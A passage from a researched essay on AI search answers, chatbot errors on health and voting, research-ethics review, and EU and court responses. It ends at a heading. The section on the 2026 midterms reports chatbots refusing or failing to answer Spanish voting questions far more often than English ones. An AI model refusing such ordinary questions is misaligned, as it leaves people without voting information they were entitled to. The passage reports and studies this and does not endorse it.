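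Ten days is fast, but that counts only the time from publication. Nobody outside Google knows how long the liver answers had been appearing or how many people had read them. DeVerna and colleagues propose the broader step of treating health as a separate category and answering only from sources that professional medical societies have vetted. Google could do that with the kind of off switch described earlier, but users would lose some useful answers.

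### Voting answers with a deadline

Elections limit the time for repair, because a correction after polling day cannot help people who have already missed the vote. The problem was known by February 2024, when Fortune (2024) carried an Associated Press report on a test by AI experts and a bipartisan group of election officials, in which popular chatbots gave false and misleading answers about how to vote. Google avoided such errors that year by stopping its Gemini chatbot from answering many questions about elections. By September 2026, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were answering more of these questions, and *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported on a study in which nearly a third of their answers about voting were incomplete or outdated.

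The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good ran the largest test before the midterms of 3 November 2026. It put questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to seven AI systems. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, Gardner (2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or out of date. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have made a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Anthropic's Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten.

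In one example from Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic said in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it got similar results on the ordinary website.

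When asked voting questions in Spanish, the systems refused, failed or gave no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A company that tracked only its error rate could count those refusals as an improvement.

Schaul and Duncan (2026) met the same difficulty in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, published by the *Washington Post*. They asked six chatbots for ballot guides for addresses in every American county and collected more than 3,000 guides. The chatbots left out the congressional district 48% of the time, and 22% of the districts they did name were wrong. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode made the fewest mistakes, mainly because they usually named no district.

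Some repairs were immediate. Amazon found the cause of its errors and paused voter guides on its Alexa assistant, and OpenAI appeared to change ChatGPT's responses after the reporters contacted it. ChatGPT had placed a Georgia county in the wrong district because a small, largely AI-written website had done so, and the site's owner corrected the page when he learned of the error. That correction helps every system that uses the page, but there are many such pages, and nobody is responsible for checking them all.

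Schaul and Duncan's findings appeared within a week of the election, after registration had closed in many states and early voting had begun. The companies had known about this type of error for more than two and a half years. OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged for Democracy Works, a nonprofit that collects official voting information, to supply their chatbots with reliable facts, but significant errors remained. Neither test measured how many voters acted on a wrong answer.

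### When other people depend on the system

In all these cases, the owner could make the repair alone by changing a weight, a list or a switch. Entrenchment matters when the repair would change something other people have built on.

Publishers are the clearest example. In a Pew Research Center study of 900 American adults that Toniolo cites, people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of searches with an AI summary and 15% of searches without one. The two groups of searches may have differed, since Google tends to summarise questions with simple answers, but the randomised experiment described earlier also found a large fall. The Italian newspaper publishers' federation calls the feature a "traffic killer", and in October 2025 it asked the country's communications regulator to investigate. It went to a regulator because publishers have little power to retaliate. A newspaper that withdrew its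 pages from Google would lose the visits it wants to protect.

Google has been slow to make concessions to publishers. In May 2026, two years after launching AI Overviews, it announced five changes that make links in its AI answers more visible (PPC Land, 2026). The same month, it added a box under every overview that leads users into a conversation with AI Mode, according to Common Sense Media's *Google Search*. Users can't turn either feature off. The links may send more readers to publishers, while the box may keep more of them on Google. Outsiders can't yet tell which effect is larger.

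Users' habits are also hard to shift. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with American desktop users. Making Google users actively choose a search engine raised Bing's share by only 1.1 percentage points. Of those paid to use Bing for two weeks, a third preferred to keep it afterwards. When the researchers changed people's default from Google to Bing, many never changed it back. Most people seem to stay with Google more from inattention than from firm attachment, so whoever sets the default has a great deal of power.

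That power is worth a lot of money. Search advertising brought Alphabet, Google's parent company, about $198 billion in 2024, more than half of its revenue. Google spent $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on phones and in browsers, so companies such as Apple and Mozilla also came to rely on that income.

Those payments were central to the American government's antitrust case against Google, which shows how long a remedy can take when it involves changing a company's business arrangements. The Justice Department sued in October 2020. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and he decided on remedies in September 2025. He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors. He refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, and he let it keep paying for default placement, partly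 because ending the payments could seriously damage the companies that had come to depend on them.

The case was still open in late 2026. State governments asked the appeals court to ban the payments, arguing that Google otherwise remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google wanted the court to overturn the whole finding, arguing that it had competed on the merits (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). Meanwhile, the two sides were still arguing before Mehta about how his remedies should work in practice. According to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, they jointly asked the appeals court to hear them as early as 9 December 2026, more than six years after the case began.

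Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that two judges have found that Google violated the law but neither has ordered a breakup. The second case concerned the tools that websites and advertisers use to buy and sell advertising space. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which supported the government in both cases. A defender of the judges could answer that courts should be careful with a service that people like, and that a forced sale is hard to reverse if it turns out badly.

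Delay also changed the question before the court. The government sued two years before ChatGPT was released. When Mehta chose his remedies, he cited competition from AI chatbots as one reason for restraint.

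## Why researchers and companies fail to anticipate harms or to act on them

A harm can reach the public because nobody thought of it, because the people who thought of it couldn't change the design, or because the people who could have found it had reasons not to look. Google doesn't seem to have expected its AI answers to recommend eating rocks. Chatbot makers, however, knew for more than two years that their systems gave wrong answers about voting, so better forecasting would not have helped voters much.

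Failing to anticipate harms and failing to act on them need different remedies. A workshop on possible harms might help a team that has never considered how its system could hurt publishers. It would do little for an engineer who has already warned her manager about those harms, and a manager whose bonus depends on clicks may never arrange the workshop.

### What computer scientists say they do

In *That's important, but...*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer scientists at 10 North American universities, half of them professors and half doctoral students or postdocs. All did applied research that might reach the public, and 18 described a case in which their work had consequences they hadn't intended. All 20 said that researchers ought to think about such consequences, but none did so proactively. Ten said they gave the subject too little time, and four said they gave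 it none. The subject came up by chance in lab meetings, or when a grant application, ethics application or conference submission required it.

Several participants trusted their institutional review board (IRB), the committee that approves research on people at American universities, to catch any problem. But according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, federal rules bar these boards from considering "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". A board reviewing a laboratory test of a new ranking would therefore protect the volunteers but not the publishers who might lose visitors if a search engine adopted the ranking.

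Elisa Hurley, executive director of PRIM&R, an organisation for people who oversee research ethics, has asked whether it is time to revisit this rule. A reader who shared her concern warned that boards could also do harm, since some of their staff would regard research supporting gun control as harmful. Mitra's agenda-setting faces the same problem, because a board that judges effects on society needs some view of what is good for society.

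Other participants thought their good intentions made harm unlikely, or that their prototypes were too far from everyday use to matter. Nearly all thought their work was at too early a stage to need such scrutiny, but none could say when it would need it. One participant released a demonstration that she expected few people to try. It received more than a million inputs from people trying to make it fail, and she spent nights debugging it.

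Researchers also fail to anticipate or act on harms partly because they lack training and reward for doing so. One new professor felt responsible for the effects of his work but "so incredibly ill-equipped to do anything useful about it". The National Academies' *Fostering Responsible Computing Research* (2022) concludes that computing researchers need different training and help from other disciplines. Universities mainly reward publications, and time spent on possible harms delays the next paper. Do and colleagues see in the pressure to publish a cause of unanticipated consequences that the sociologist Robert Merton, in 1936, called the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which people want an immediate result so much that they ignore what else may follow.

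Twenty interviews can't show how common these habits are. People may also exaggerate how much a subject matters to them when an interviewer asks about it. The participants' admission that they do little about it is more believable because it doesn't flatter them. The interviews also suggest that researchers will change course once a harm becomes vivid. Thirteen participants said that an unintended consequence had affected their later decisions, and a few had dropped a project or an idea. One student's adviser had rejected an idea at the outset because people might misuse it.

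### Failures of imagination

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke used the phrase "failure of imagination" for a picture of the future that is too limited to include what actually happens. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* applies it to people who build AI. Designers of a ranking system most easily forget the people who appear in it without using it, such as musicians on Spotify or lecturers on Rate My Professors. A designer who thinks only about the person typing a query will miss them.

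Boyarskaya and her co-authors found related blind spots in 35 statements that researchers wrote about the effects of their own work. Some researchers counted a company's gain as a gain for everyone, or assumed that only malicious users could cause harm. Others treated a technical improvement as a social benefit in itself. The statements were early drafts, and the paper doesn't report how often each pattern occurred, but it shows how someone can consider harm and still overlook the people most likely to suffer it.

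NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began requiring those statements in 2020. Every paper had to discuss its possible effects on society, good and bad. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The median length was 138 words, with a range from "Not applicable" to 4,337 words in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, as the rules allowed for very theoretical work, but three quarters of the papers on theory included some discussion.

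For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 of these statements to see what people wrote about.

| Subject | Share of statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Jobs and work | 6% |
| Misinformation and other effects on media | 6% |

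Machine-learning researchers already aimed for efficiency and robustness, and authors often presented these as benefits without explaining who would gain. Authors indicated who should deal with a possible harm in only 24% of the statements, and in many of those they pointed to companies or others closer to the product.

Authors had little reason to put more effort into the broader impact statements that NeurIPS began requiring in 2020. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers, about three quarters of whom had submitted a paper. Most of those had spent less than two hours on the statement, and more than 75% believed that reviewers had ignored it. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Some found the exercise useful, however, and 92% said that examples would have helped. Many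 authors had also nearly finished their research when NeurIPS announced the requirement.

NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist in 2021. The current version asks authors to consider harms from technology that works as intended as well as from errors and misuse, which would cover a publisher who loses visitors to a correct AI answer. But authors can still answer in one line. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) says that its authors did not believe their work had direct effects on society. That may be right for a study of how language models work internally, but a reader can't tell from one sentence whether they had thought about it. Better guidance can also lead to boilerplate that only looks more thoughtful. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) acknowledges that researchers might treat its own list of harms as boxes to tick.

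### When a reviewer has already named the harm

At ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, reviewers can tick a box to flag an ethical concern. ICLR publishes its reviews even for rejected papers, so outsiders can see what authors did with the criticism. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte et al., 2026) traced 446 flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn and later reappeared elsewhere.

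In 217 cases (49%), the new version showed no change related to the concern. In another 153 (34%), the authors mainly changed the wording, for instance by adding a discussion of possible harm. In the remaining 76 (17%), they changed the research or the procedures around it. Some removed details that identified people, obtained consent, restricted access to data or added safety tests.

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after a rejection. New reviewers at the next conference might not notice the problem. Only three of the 25 authors the researchers approached agreed to an interview, and one of them described peer review as "mostly to filter out papers".

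The 17% figure may understate the influence of the flags, because the study could not include projects that authors abandoned after a flag. Some flags were probably mistaken, and ignoring those was reasonable. But some of the 76 changes may have had nothing to do with the reviewer. Still, it is hard to blame everything on a lack of foresight, because someone had described the concern in writing in each case and most authors changed nothing.

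Nishi and colleagues suggest that authors confidentially tell the next conference about ethics flags their paper received at an earlier one. They also want a short ethics submission before the full paper, while researchers can still choose different data or a different experiment.

### Tying foresight to funding

Stanford University intervenes earlier still, before it funds the research. Researchers who want money from its AI institute must describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. Academics from fields such as medicine, philosophy and sociology read the plan, and the institute releases the grant only after the researchers complete this Ethics and Society Review. Funders more often ask only about benefits. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) observes that this gives applicants little incentive to mention harm.

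*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) reports that in the first year the panel considered six large proposals and 35 small ones. It asked for a further response from all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported every proposal. Many applicants had at first argued that risks were unlikely instead of planning for them, so the organisers changed the form to ask for specific measures.

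One team wanted to build AI tutors that would keep students engaged over the long term. The panel pointed out that such a tutor might learn to focus on students who were likely to stay anyway and neglect those most at risk of dropping out. A recommender that learns from engagement could fail in the same way. The researchers agreed to work with experts in educational equality and to test the tutor on different groups.

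Another team was developing a sensor that could detect stress at work, which an employer might use to monitor staff. After discussion, the researchers promised to explain their privacy protections in every paper about the project. The panel accepted this, but a company that later builds such a sensor doesn't have to adopt the protections.

Researchers from 23 of the small projects answered a survey, and 58% said the review had influenced their design. With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from 37% to 77%. All were willing to go through the review again, but 37% of those the panel had not asked for a further response would do so only if Stanford required it. In interviews with 16 researchers, four named a concrete change to their project, including one who had decided to make privacy the main research question. Six expected the review to affect work that had barely begun, and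 five reported no effect. The remaining researcher had already collected the data that the panel asked about.

These are participants' own accounts, and some had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. By November 2024 the panel had considered more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million in research funds. Stanford HAI (2024) reports that bias came up in 80% of them and deliberate misuse in 61%, but gives no count of the promises researchers kept. Nobody has shown that the review prevented a harm. It appears to get researchers to consider risks while they can still change their plans, and because funding depends on the review, they can't take the same proposal to a more lenient panel at the institute.

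### Incentives inside companies

A company could copy this method by withholding staff or computing power from a product team until it has a credible plan. But the company would have to accept delays, and much of the pressure inside a company is to avoid them.

Search engines and social media platforms earn most of their money from adverts. A change that keeps people on the page can therefore pay for itself quickly, while no team's budget accounts for the harm to a publisher or a misinformed voter. *Addressing Harms* (Griffin, 2024) presents a task force's argument that companies often reward employees for such local benefits and rarely for finding problems. The task force concludes that many harms are "willfully unforeseen". If a search team studies how its new feature affects newspapers and finds serious damage, it has to delay the feature or launch it knowing about the damage. By never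 doing the study, the team avoids both that choice and creating a document that might be used in court.

Do and colleagues cite a related complaint that people now usually speak of "unintended" consequences, whereas Merton wrote of "unanticipated" ones. "Unintended" also covers harms that somebody foresaw and accepted. A company can truthfully say that it never intended to reduce visits to newspapers, even if its engineers expected visits to fall.

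The task force's explanation is plausible but hard to prove in a particular case, because almost any harm looks foreseeable afterwards. The article gives no evidence of what the companies knew in its own examples, such as biased hiring software. Evidence that a company refused an inexpensive test or stopped collecting embarrassing data would make the explanation more convincing. At Facebook, by contrast, leaked documents show that staff looked for harm and measured it, and that senior managers then hesitated to act.

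Competition gives even a well-meaning company a reason to hurry. In an invented example, two search companies can each launch an AI answer feature now or test it for six more months. If both test, each earns 10. If both launch now, each earns 8, because errors drive some users away. If only one launches now, it earns 14 and the other earns 4. Each company therefore earns more by launching now, whatever its rival does, even though both would earn more if both tested than if both launched.

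Companies are less tempted to rush where users rarely switch. In the field experiment on search defaults, very few Google users moved to Bing when they were made to choose a search engine, which suggests that Google could have delayed somewhat without losing many users. But Bing was another search engine, and chatbots may have been a greater threat to Google.

Researchers at companies often can't fix the problems they find. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact of Their Work* (2024) presents a form that researchers use to consider possible misuse, abuse and intended use, and to decide which risks deserve priority. Those who can't make the necessary changes themselves then consider how they could encourage other people to do so, which is sensible but leaves the researchers dependent on persuasion.

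### What academics can study

Academics outside the companies have even less influence over a platform, and they usually can't see how people use it. Mitra argues that researchers should use search logs to find out which harms are common, but he knows of very few studies of fair ranking that do. Researchers studying the quality of search results also need company data, but he believes the shortage is much worse in fairness research. He suspects that economic interests partly explain the difference, because companies have more to gain from sharing data with outsiders who might improve their rankings than with those who might find discrimination in them.

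Researchers also tend to ask questions that the available data can answer. If a company releases queries and clicks but no complaints, academics can use the data to predict clicks better, but they can't learn which results upset people. Outsiders have partly worked around this, for example with the automated accounts that tested YouTube and the browser extension that reordered feeds on X. These methods show what a system displays and sometimes how volunteers react to a change, but not how many ordinary users saw a harmful result.

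Many academics also have financial ties to the companies they might criticise. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) looked for such ties among 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, counting any past funding or employment by a large technology company. It found ties for 125 professors and none for 23, and could not determine whether the other 119 had any. The share of professors with ties is therefore between 47% and 91%. Ashurst and colleagues found that about a third of the NeurIPS papers from 2020 had both academic and industry affiliations.

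Companies' money and data may affect which projects researchers start more than what they write. A grant doesn't prove that a company influenced what somebody wrote. Mitra, after all, wrote *Search and Society* while working for Microsoft. But a doctoral student who hopes for an internship and a dataset has a reason to choose a topic that companies welcome, and no one will see the study she decided against.

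### Is the main problem a lack of power?

The ICLR flags and Facebook's documents suggest that people often see harms coming and lack only the power to prevent them. This was true in many cases inside large companies. It was also true of outside critics such as Shah and Bender, who described several faults of AI answers two years before Google gave such answers to all its American users.

A lack of authority doesn't explain why most of the professors whom Do and colleagues interviewed had not made a habit of looking for harm, since a professor who runs a laboratory can usually change a research question or cancel a demonstration. Nor does it explain the blind spots in the NeurIPS statements, where researchers could write about anyone they chose. In these cases a lack of foresight, time or reward is a better explanation.

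The surviving evidence also makes managers' power to overrule staff seem a more important cause of these failures than it is. When staff foresee a harm and managers overrule them, the staff leave memos that someone can leak. Harms that nobody foresaw leave no such memos, so collections of scandals underrepresent them.

Somebody in a company usually has the power to stop a launch, but the people who notice a harm often don't, and those who do may lose money by stopping it. A trial could distinguish failure to foresee harms from failure to act on them by giving teams harm-finding tools and giving some of those teams a reviewer who can delay the launch. If the tools alone changed what teams released, lack of foresight would have been the main obstacle. Stanford's review combines advice with control over funding, so its results can't show which matters more.

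### Obstacles that remain after release

Most of these obstacles also make it harder to repair a system that people already use.

| Obstacle | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of imagination | Nobody tests for the harm | Nobody measures it, though a user or journalist may report it |
| Revenue from adverts and engagement | A safer design may earn less | A repair may reduce income the company already receives |
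| Competition | A rival may launch first | A company that removes a popular feature may lose users |
| Distance from those affected | Designers don't hear their concerns | Complaints may not reach anyone who can act |
| Outsiders' lack of access | They can't test the system | They can see what it shows, but seldom what happens to people |
| Academic rewards | Thinking about harm delays a paper | Correcting an old paper earns little credit |

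Revenue and competition make it at least as hard to fix harms as to anticipate them. Before launch, a manager compares two income forecasts, but afterwards she can see exactly how much a feature earns and which team's targets depend on it. Academics face a similar problem. Two researchers in Do and colleagues' study discovered a harm after publication and wanted to warn readers, but found that they would have to retract their paper or add substantial new work to it.

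Developers sometimes fail to apply known remedies. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) examined reports of AI incidents and the difficulties of developers who build products on models that others have trained. More than half of the incidents involved unreliable models, and 30.9% involved irresponsible use, unintended use or overreliance on the software. Developers could have prevented some of these failures by applying published research.

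Failures of imagination, by contrast, hinder anticipation more than mitigation, because after release other people may notice what the designers missed. Outsiders can also use evidence from a released system to pressure the company, as reporters did with Amazon's voter guides, but they can find much less evidence of harm from private conversations.

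## What the law requires before and after release

Law can change what a company stands to lose by launching too early. A legislature can require companies to look for harms before release, and the European Union has done so through a detailed set of duties. Courts can also hold companies liable for harms after release. In 2026 a German court and American juries extended this liability to AI answers and social media feeds.

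### The EU's duty to look for risks

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these companies to identify the "systemic risks" that arise from the design, algorithms or use of their services. These include illegal content and foreseeable harm to elections, public health, children and fundamental rights. Since those rights include media pluralism, a search company should in principle consider how a new feature would affect newspapers.

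A company must make this assessment every year and before launching any feature "likely to have a critical impact" on the risks. Article 35 requires the company to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds, and Article 37 requires it to pay for a yearly independent audit. The European Commission, the EU's executive, shares supervision with national regulators and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

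The DSA therefore requires the modest form of anticipation. It doesn't address whether a service should exist or who should own it, so mitigation under the DSA means repairing a service, before or after release, without questioning its purpose. A company can launch without the Commission's permission as long as it has done the assessment.

### TikTok Lite

The first serious test of the pre-launch duty came in April 2024, when TikTok released a new app, TikTok Lite, in France and Spain. According to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*, users could earn points for tasks such as watching videos, liking content, following creators and inviting friends. The Commission feared that the rewards would be addictive, especially for children.

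The European Commission asked TikTok for information on 17 April and opened formal proceedings on 22 April. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *TikTok to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite rewards programme from the EU* (2024) confirms that TikTok had not assessed the programme's risks before launching it. The company suspended the rewards soon after the proceedings began. On 5 August the Commission legally bound TikTok to its promises to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get around the withdrawal. The case took 105 days and, according to Tech Monitor, was the first the Commission closed under the DSA.

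The duty failed in its main purpose, since TikTok launched the programme without an assessment. But it let the Commission act quickly, because a missing assessment is easy to establish, while proving that a rewards scheme harms children could take years of research. TikTok also had little to lose by giving way, because the programme was a few weeks old and ran in only two countries.

The Commission has moved much more slowly against TikTok's main app. It opened a wider investigation in February 2024 and didn't issue preliminary findings about the app's addictive design until 2026. The two cases fit the Collingridge dilemma. The Commission could stop TikTok Lite easily but knew very little about its effects. There were years of evidence about the main app, but it was harder to change because TikTok's business was built on its feed.

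### AI answers and the British version of the duty

AI answers in search are an obvious candidate for a pre-launch assessment, since they can affect both public health and the press. But the company first judges whether a feature's impact is likely to be "critical". The European Commission says in its guidance on the DSA that companies must send it their pre-launch reports as soon as they finish them. Doctors and newspaper editors, who might spot a harm missing from a report, have no right to see it before the launch, so they can't correct it in time.

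Public scrutiny comes much later. The DSA began to apply to the first 19 very large services in August 2023, and their first audits were due about a year later. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group's *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* appeared in March 2025, about 19 months after the DSA began to apply to those services. By then a company could have launched a feature, changed it several times and withdrawn it.

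The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 has a similar rule with a lower threshold than the European one. Providers of both small and large services must carry out a further risk assessment before making any significant change to a service's design or operation. But these assessments cover fewer of the harms discussed here, because they concern only illegal content and content harmful to children. A search company would have to assess whether AI answers make illegal material easier to find, but not whether they reduce newspapers' readership.

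### What the Commission has done with the assessments

The Commission has begun to punish companies for poor assessments as well as missing ones. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026) reports that the Commission fined Temu, an online marketplace, €200 million. Temu had based its assessment on general information about online shopping and hadn't properly examined its own service, including whether its recommender system promoted illegal products.

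In October 2026 the Commission accepted Temu's plan to fix this. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026), Temu promised a risk analysis specific to its platform, with reliable measures of whether its precautions work. It will examine whether its recommender spreads illegal goods and whether sellers manipulate the system to promote them. A recommender team could have asked both questions before launch.

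The EU fined another marketplace, AliExpress, a record €550 million in July 2026 after an 18-month investigation, according to The Munich Eye's *EU Imposes Record Fine on AliExpress for Digital Services Act Violations*. The Commission found that AliExpress had done too little to keep prohibited, unsafe and counterfeit products off its site.

Cases about social media feeds are less advanced. Sarah K reports preliminary findings against TikTok, Facebook and Instagram over features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations. A preliminary finding lets the company see the case against it and reply before any decision on whether it broke the law. The European Commission (2026) listed another preliminary finding against TikTok in its round-up for November 2026. At the end of that month it also accepted commitments from Meta to make complaints easier on Facebook and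 Instagram, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026). Easier complaints should help with correction after release.

### Google's own words

The DSA mostly sets out what a company must do regardless of who is hurt, while liability concerns harm to a particular victim. For ordinary search results, German courts have long held a search engine responsible for unlawful material on other people's pages only after somebody has told it about an obvious violation. That rule suits correction after release, but on 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich declined to apply it to Google's AI Overviews.

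The case began in January, when someone searched for a Munich publisher's name together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview answered yes, describing the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It linked the publisher and a related company to subscription traps run by unrelated firms. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publisher or the related company.

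The publishers complained on 2 February by letter and email. Google answered that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address, so they complained again through its online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Google eventually corrected the answer, but only after the publishers had hired a lawyer. Later overviews warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm.

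LG München I (2026) treated the overviews as Google's own statements because they summarised the sources in new words, arranged them under new headings and gave advice. Above all, they made claims that none of the linked pages contained. The court added that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue over such claims, since the owners of the linked pages had never made them.

Google relied on a 2018 decision by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which had held that search engines have no general duty to check pages because the internet would be unusable without search engines. The Munich judges replied that people can manage with links alone. They also thought Google could compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone. Engineers can build this precaution into a system before release. Xu and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that 11% of claims in a sample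 of overviews lacked support in the cited pages.

Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court answered that a newspaper is responsible for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it. It added that overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check them.

The court ordered Google not to repeat most of the disputed statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, but awarded no damages. It did not decide whether Google's duty to check begins only after a complaint, because these publishers had complained. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the publishers lost on two statements, one of which appeared in neither overview.

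Google said it would appeal (Connor, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, 2026). It maintains that overviews "reflect" information already on the web (The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). That is a weak reply here, since the court found that the connection with the other firms did not appear on any of the linked pages.

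Other German decisions suggest where the limits may lie. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted that Google could be liable for a false overview, but dismissed the claim because the overview in question wasn't false. On 1 June 2026 a Berlin court sided with Google in a dispute over AI texts that named branded perfumes and linked to sellers of cheaper imitations. According to SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), the texts stayed close to the search results, and the court didn't think Google was using the brands to advertise anything of its own. The Berlin case concerned trademarks, so it doesn't contradict the Munich one. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) expects the Federal Court of Justice to consider AI-generated statements through a separate case from Hamm.

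The Munich ruling protects people and businesses that an AI answer describes falsely. It gives much less protection to someone who acts on a wrong answer about a medicine, and none to a newspaper that loses readers to accurate AI answers.

### The American trials over addictive design

In the United States, a law called Section 230 generally protects online services from liability for what their users post, so lawyers for young users have sued over the services' design instead. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman who said that Instagram and YouTube had damaged her mental health. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that this was the first jury to find that social media apps should be treated as defective products. The jurors concluded that the companies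 had deliberately made their apps addictive and that executives knew this and failed to protect young users.

The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta owing $2.1 million of the punitive damages and YouTube $900,000 (Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026)). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. Meta and YouTube argued that their platforms were safe for most young users. That may be true, but a great many others could still be harmed.

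A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million. San Mateo Daily Journal's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* reports that the state's attorney general brought that case under consumer protection law, and that investigators had posed as children and recorded the sexual solicitations they received. The verdict is therefore weaker evidence about the legal risks of feed design, despite the larger sum.

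The Los Angeles verdict is not final. A judge refused in June to overturn it (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta and Google appealed in July (KFBK News Radio's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026). It was a test case that may influence thousands of similar claims. The $6 million award is trivial for either company, but 2,000 awards of that size would total $12 billion.

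The verdict also doesn't establish how often the design harms people, because a jury decides only whether it harmed one person, on the evidence before it. A company deciding how to build its next feed still needs evidence of that frequency.

### What liability rewards

Liability makes a company pay for damage it might otherwise ignore. In the earlier example of a £2 million precaution, a company that counted only a tenth of the monthly damage would wait unless repair took more than 140 months. If it expected to pay half the damage, that threshold would fall to 28 months.

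Most people who are harmed never sue, and many can't prove what caused the harm. Punitive damages can partly make up for this. In Los Angeles, they doubled the award. If the compensation matched the plaintiff's loss and half of the people harmed in the same way won similar awards, the companies would pay for all of the harm. If one in a hundred won, the companies would pay for 2% of it.

Liability can also discourage a company from looking for harm. Under negligence law, a company is usually responsible for harms it knew or should have known about. If an engineer writes a memo predicting that a feed will keep children awake, the memo helps a plaintiff prove that the company knew, and may also help her win punitive damages. A manager who has read about the Los Angeles trial might therefore tell the engineer to raise such concerns by phone instead of in writing.

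The phrase "should have known" limits this effect, because a company can't escape liability by remaining ignorant of something a careful competitor would have discovered. A company that acted on its records can also use them to show the jury that it took reasonable care. Managers are most tempted to write nothing down when they don't expect to fix what their staff find.

| Legal rule | When the company is responsible | Effect on written warnings |
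|---|---|---|
| German rule for ordinary search links | After somebody reports an obvious violation | Little, since the duty starts with the report |
| Munich ruling on AI answers | When it publishes an unlawful statement of its own, whether or not it was at fault | Little, since the victim needn't prove what the company knew |
| American negligence law | When it fails to take reasonable care against a harm it knew or should have known about | A warning that managers ignored can count against them |
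| DSA risk assessment | When the assessment is missing or inadequate | The company has to produce one |

The DSA counters the incentive to avoid written records. TikTok couldn't protect itself by having no risk assessment for TikTok Lite, because the missing assessment was the problem. Companies must also keep the supporting documents for their assessments for three years, according to PPC Land's *Systemic risk*. But a company that must write an assessment, and worries that an American lawyer may one day read it, has a strong incentive to describe the risks in the vaguest terms the Commission will accept.

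### Paperwork, self-assessment and delay

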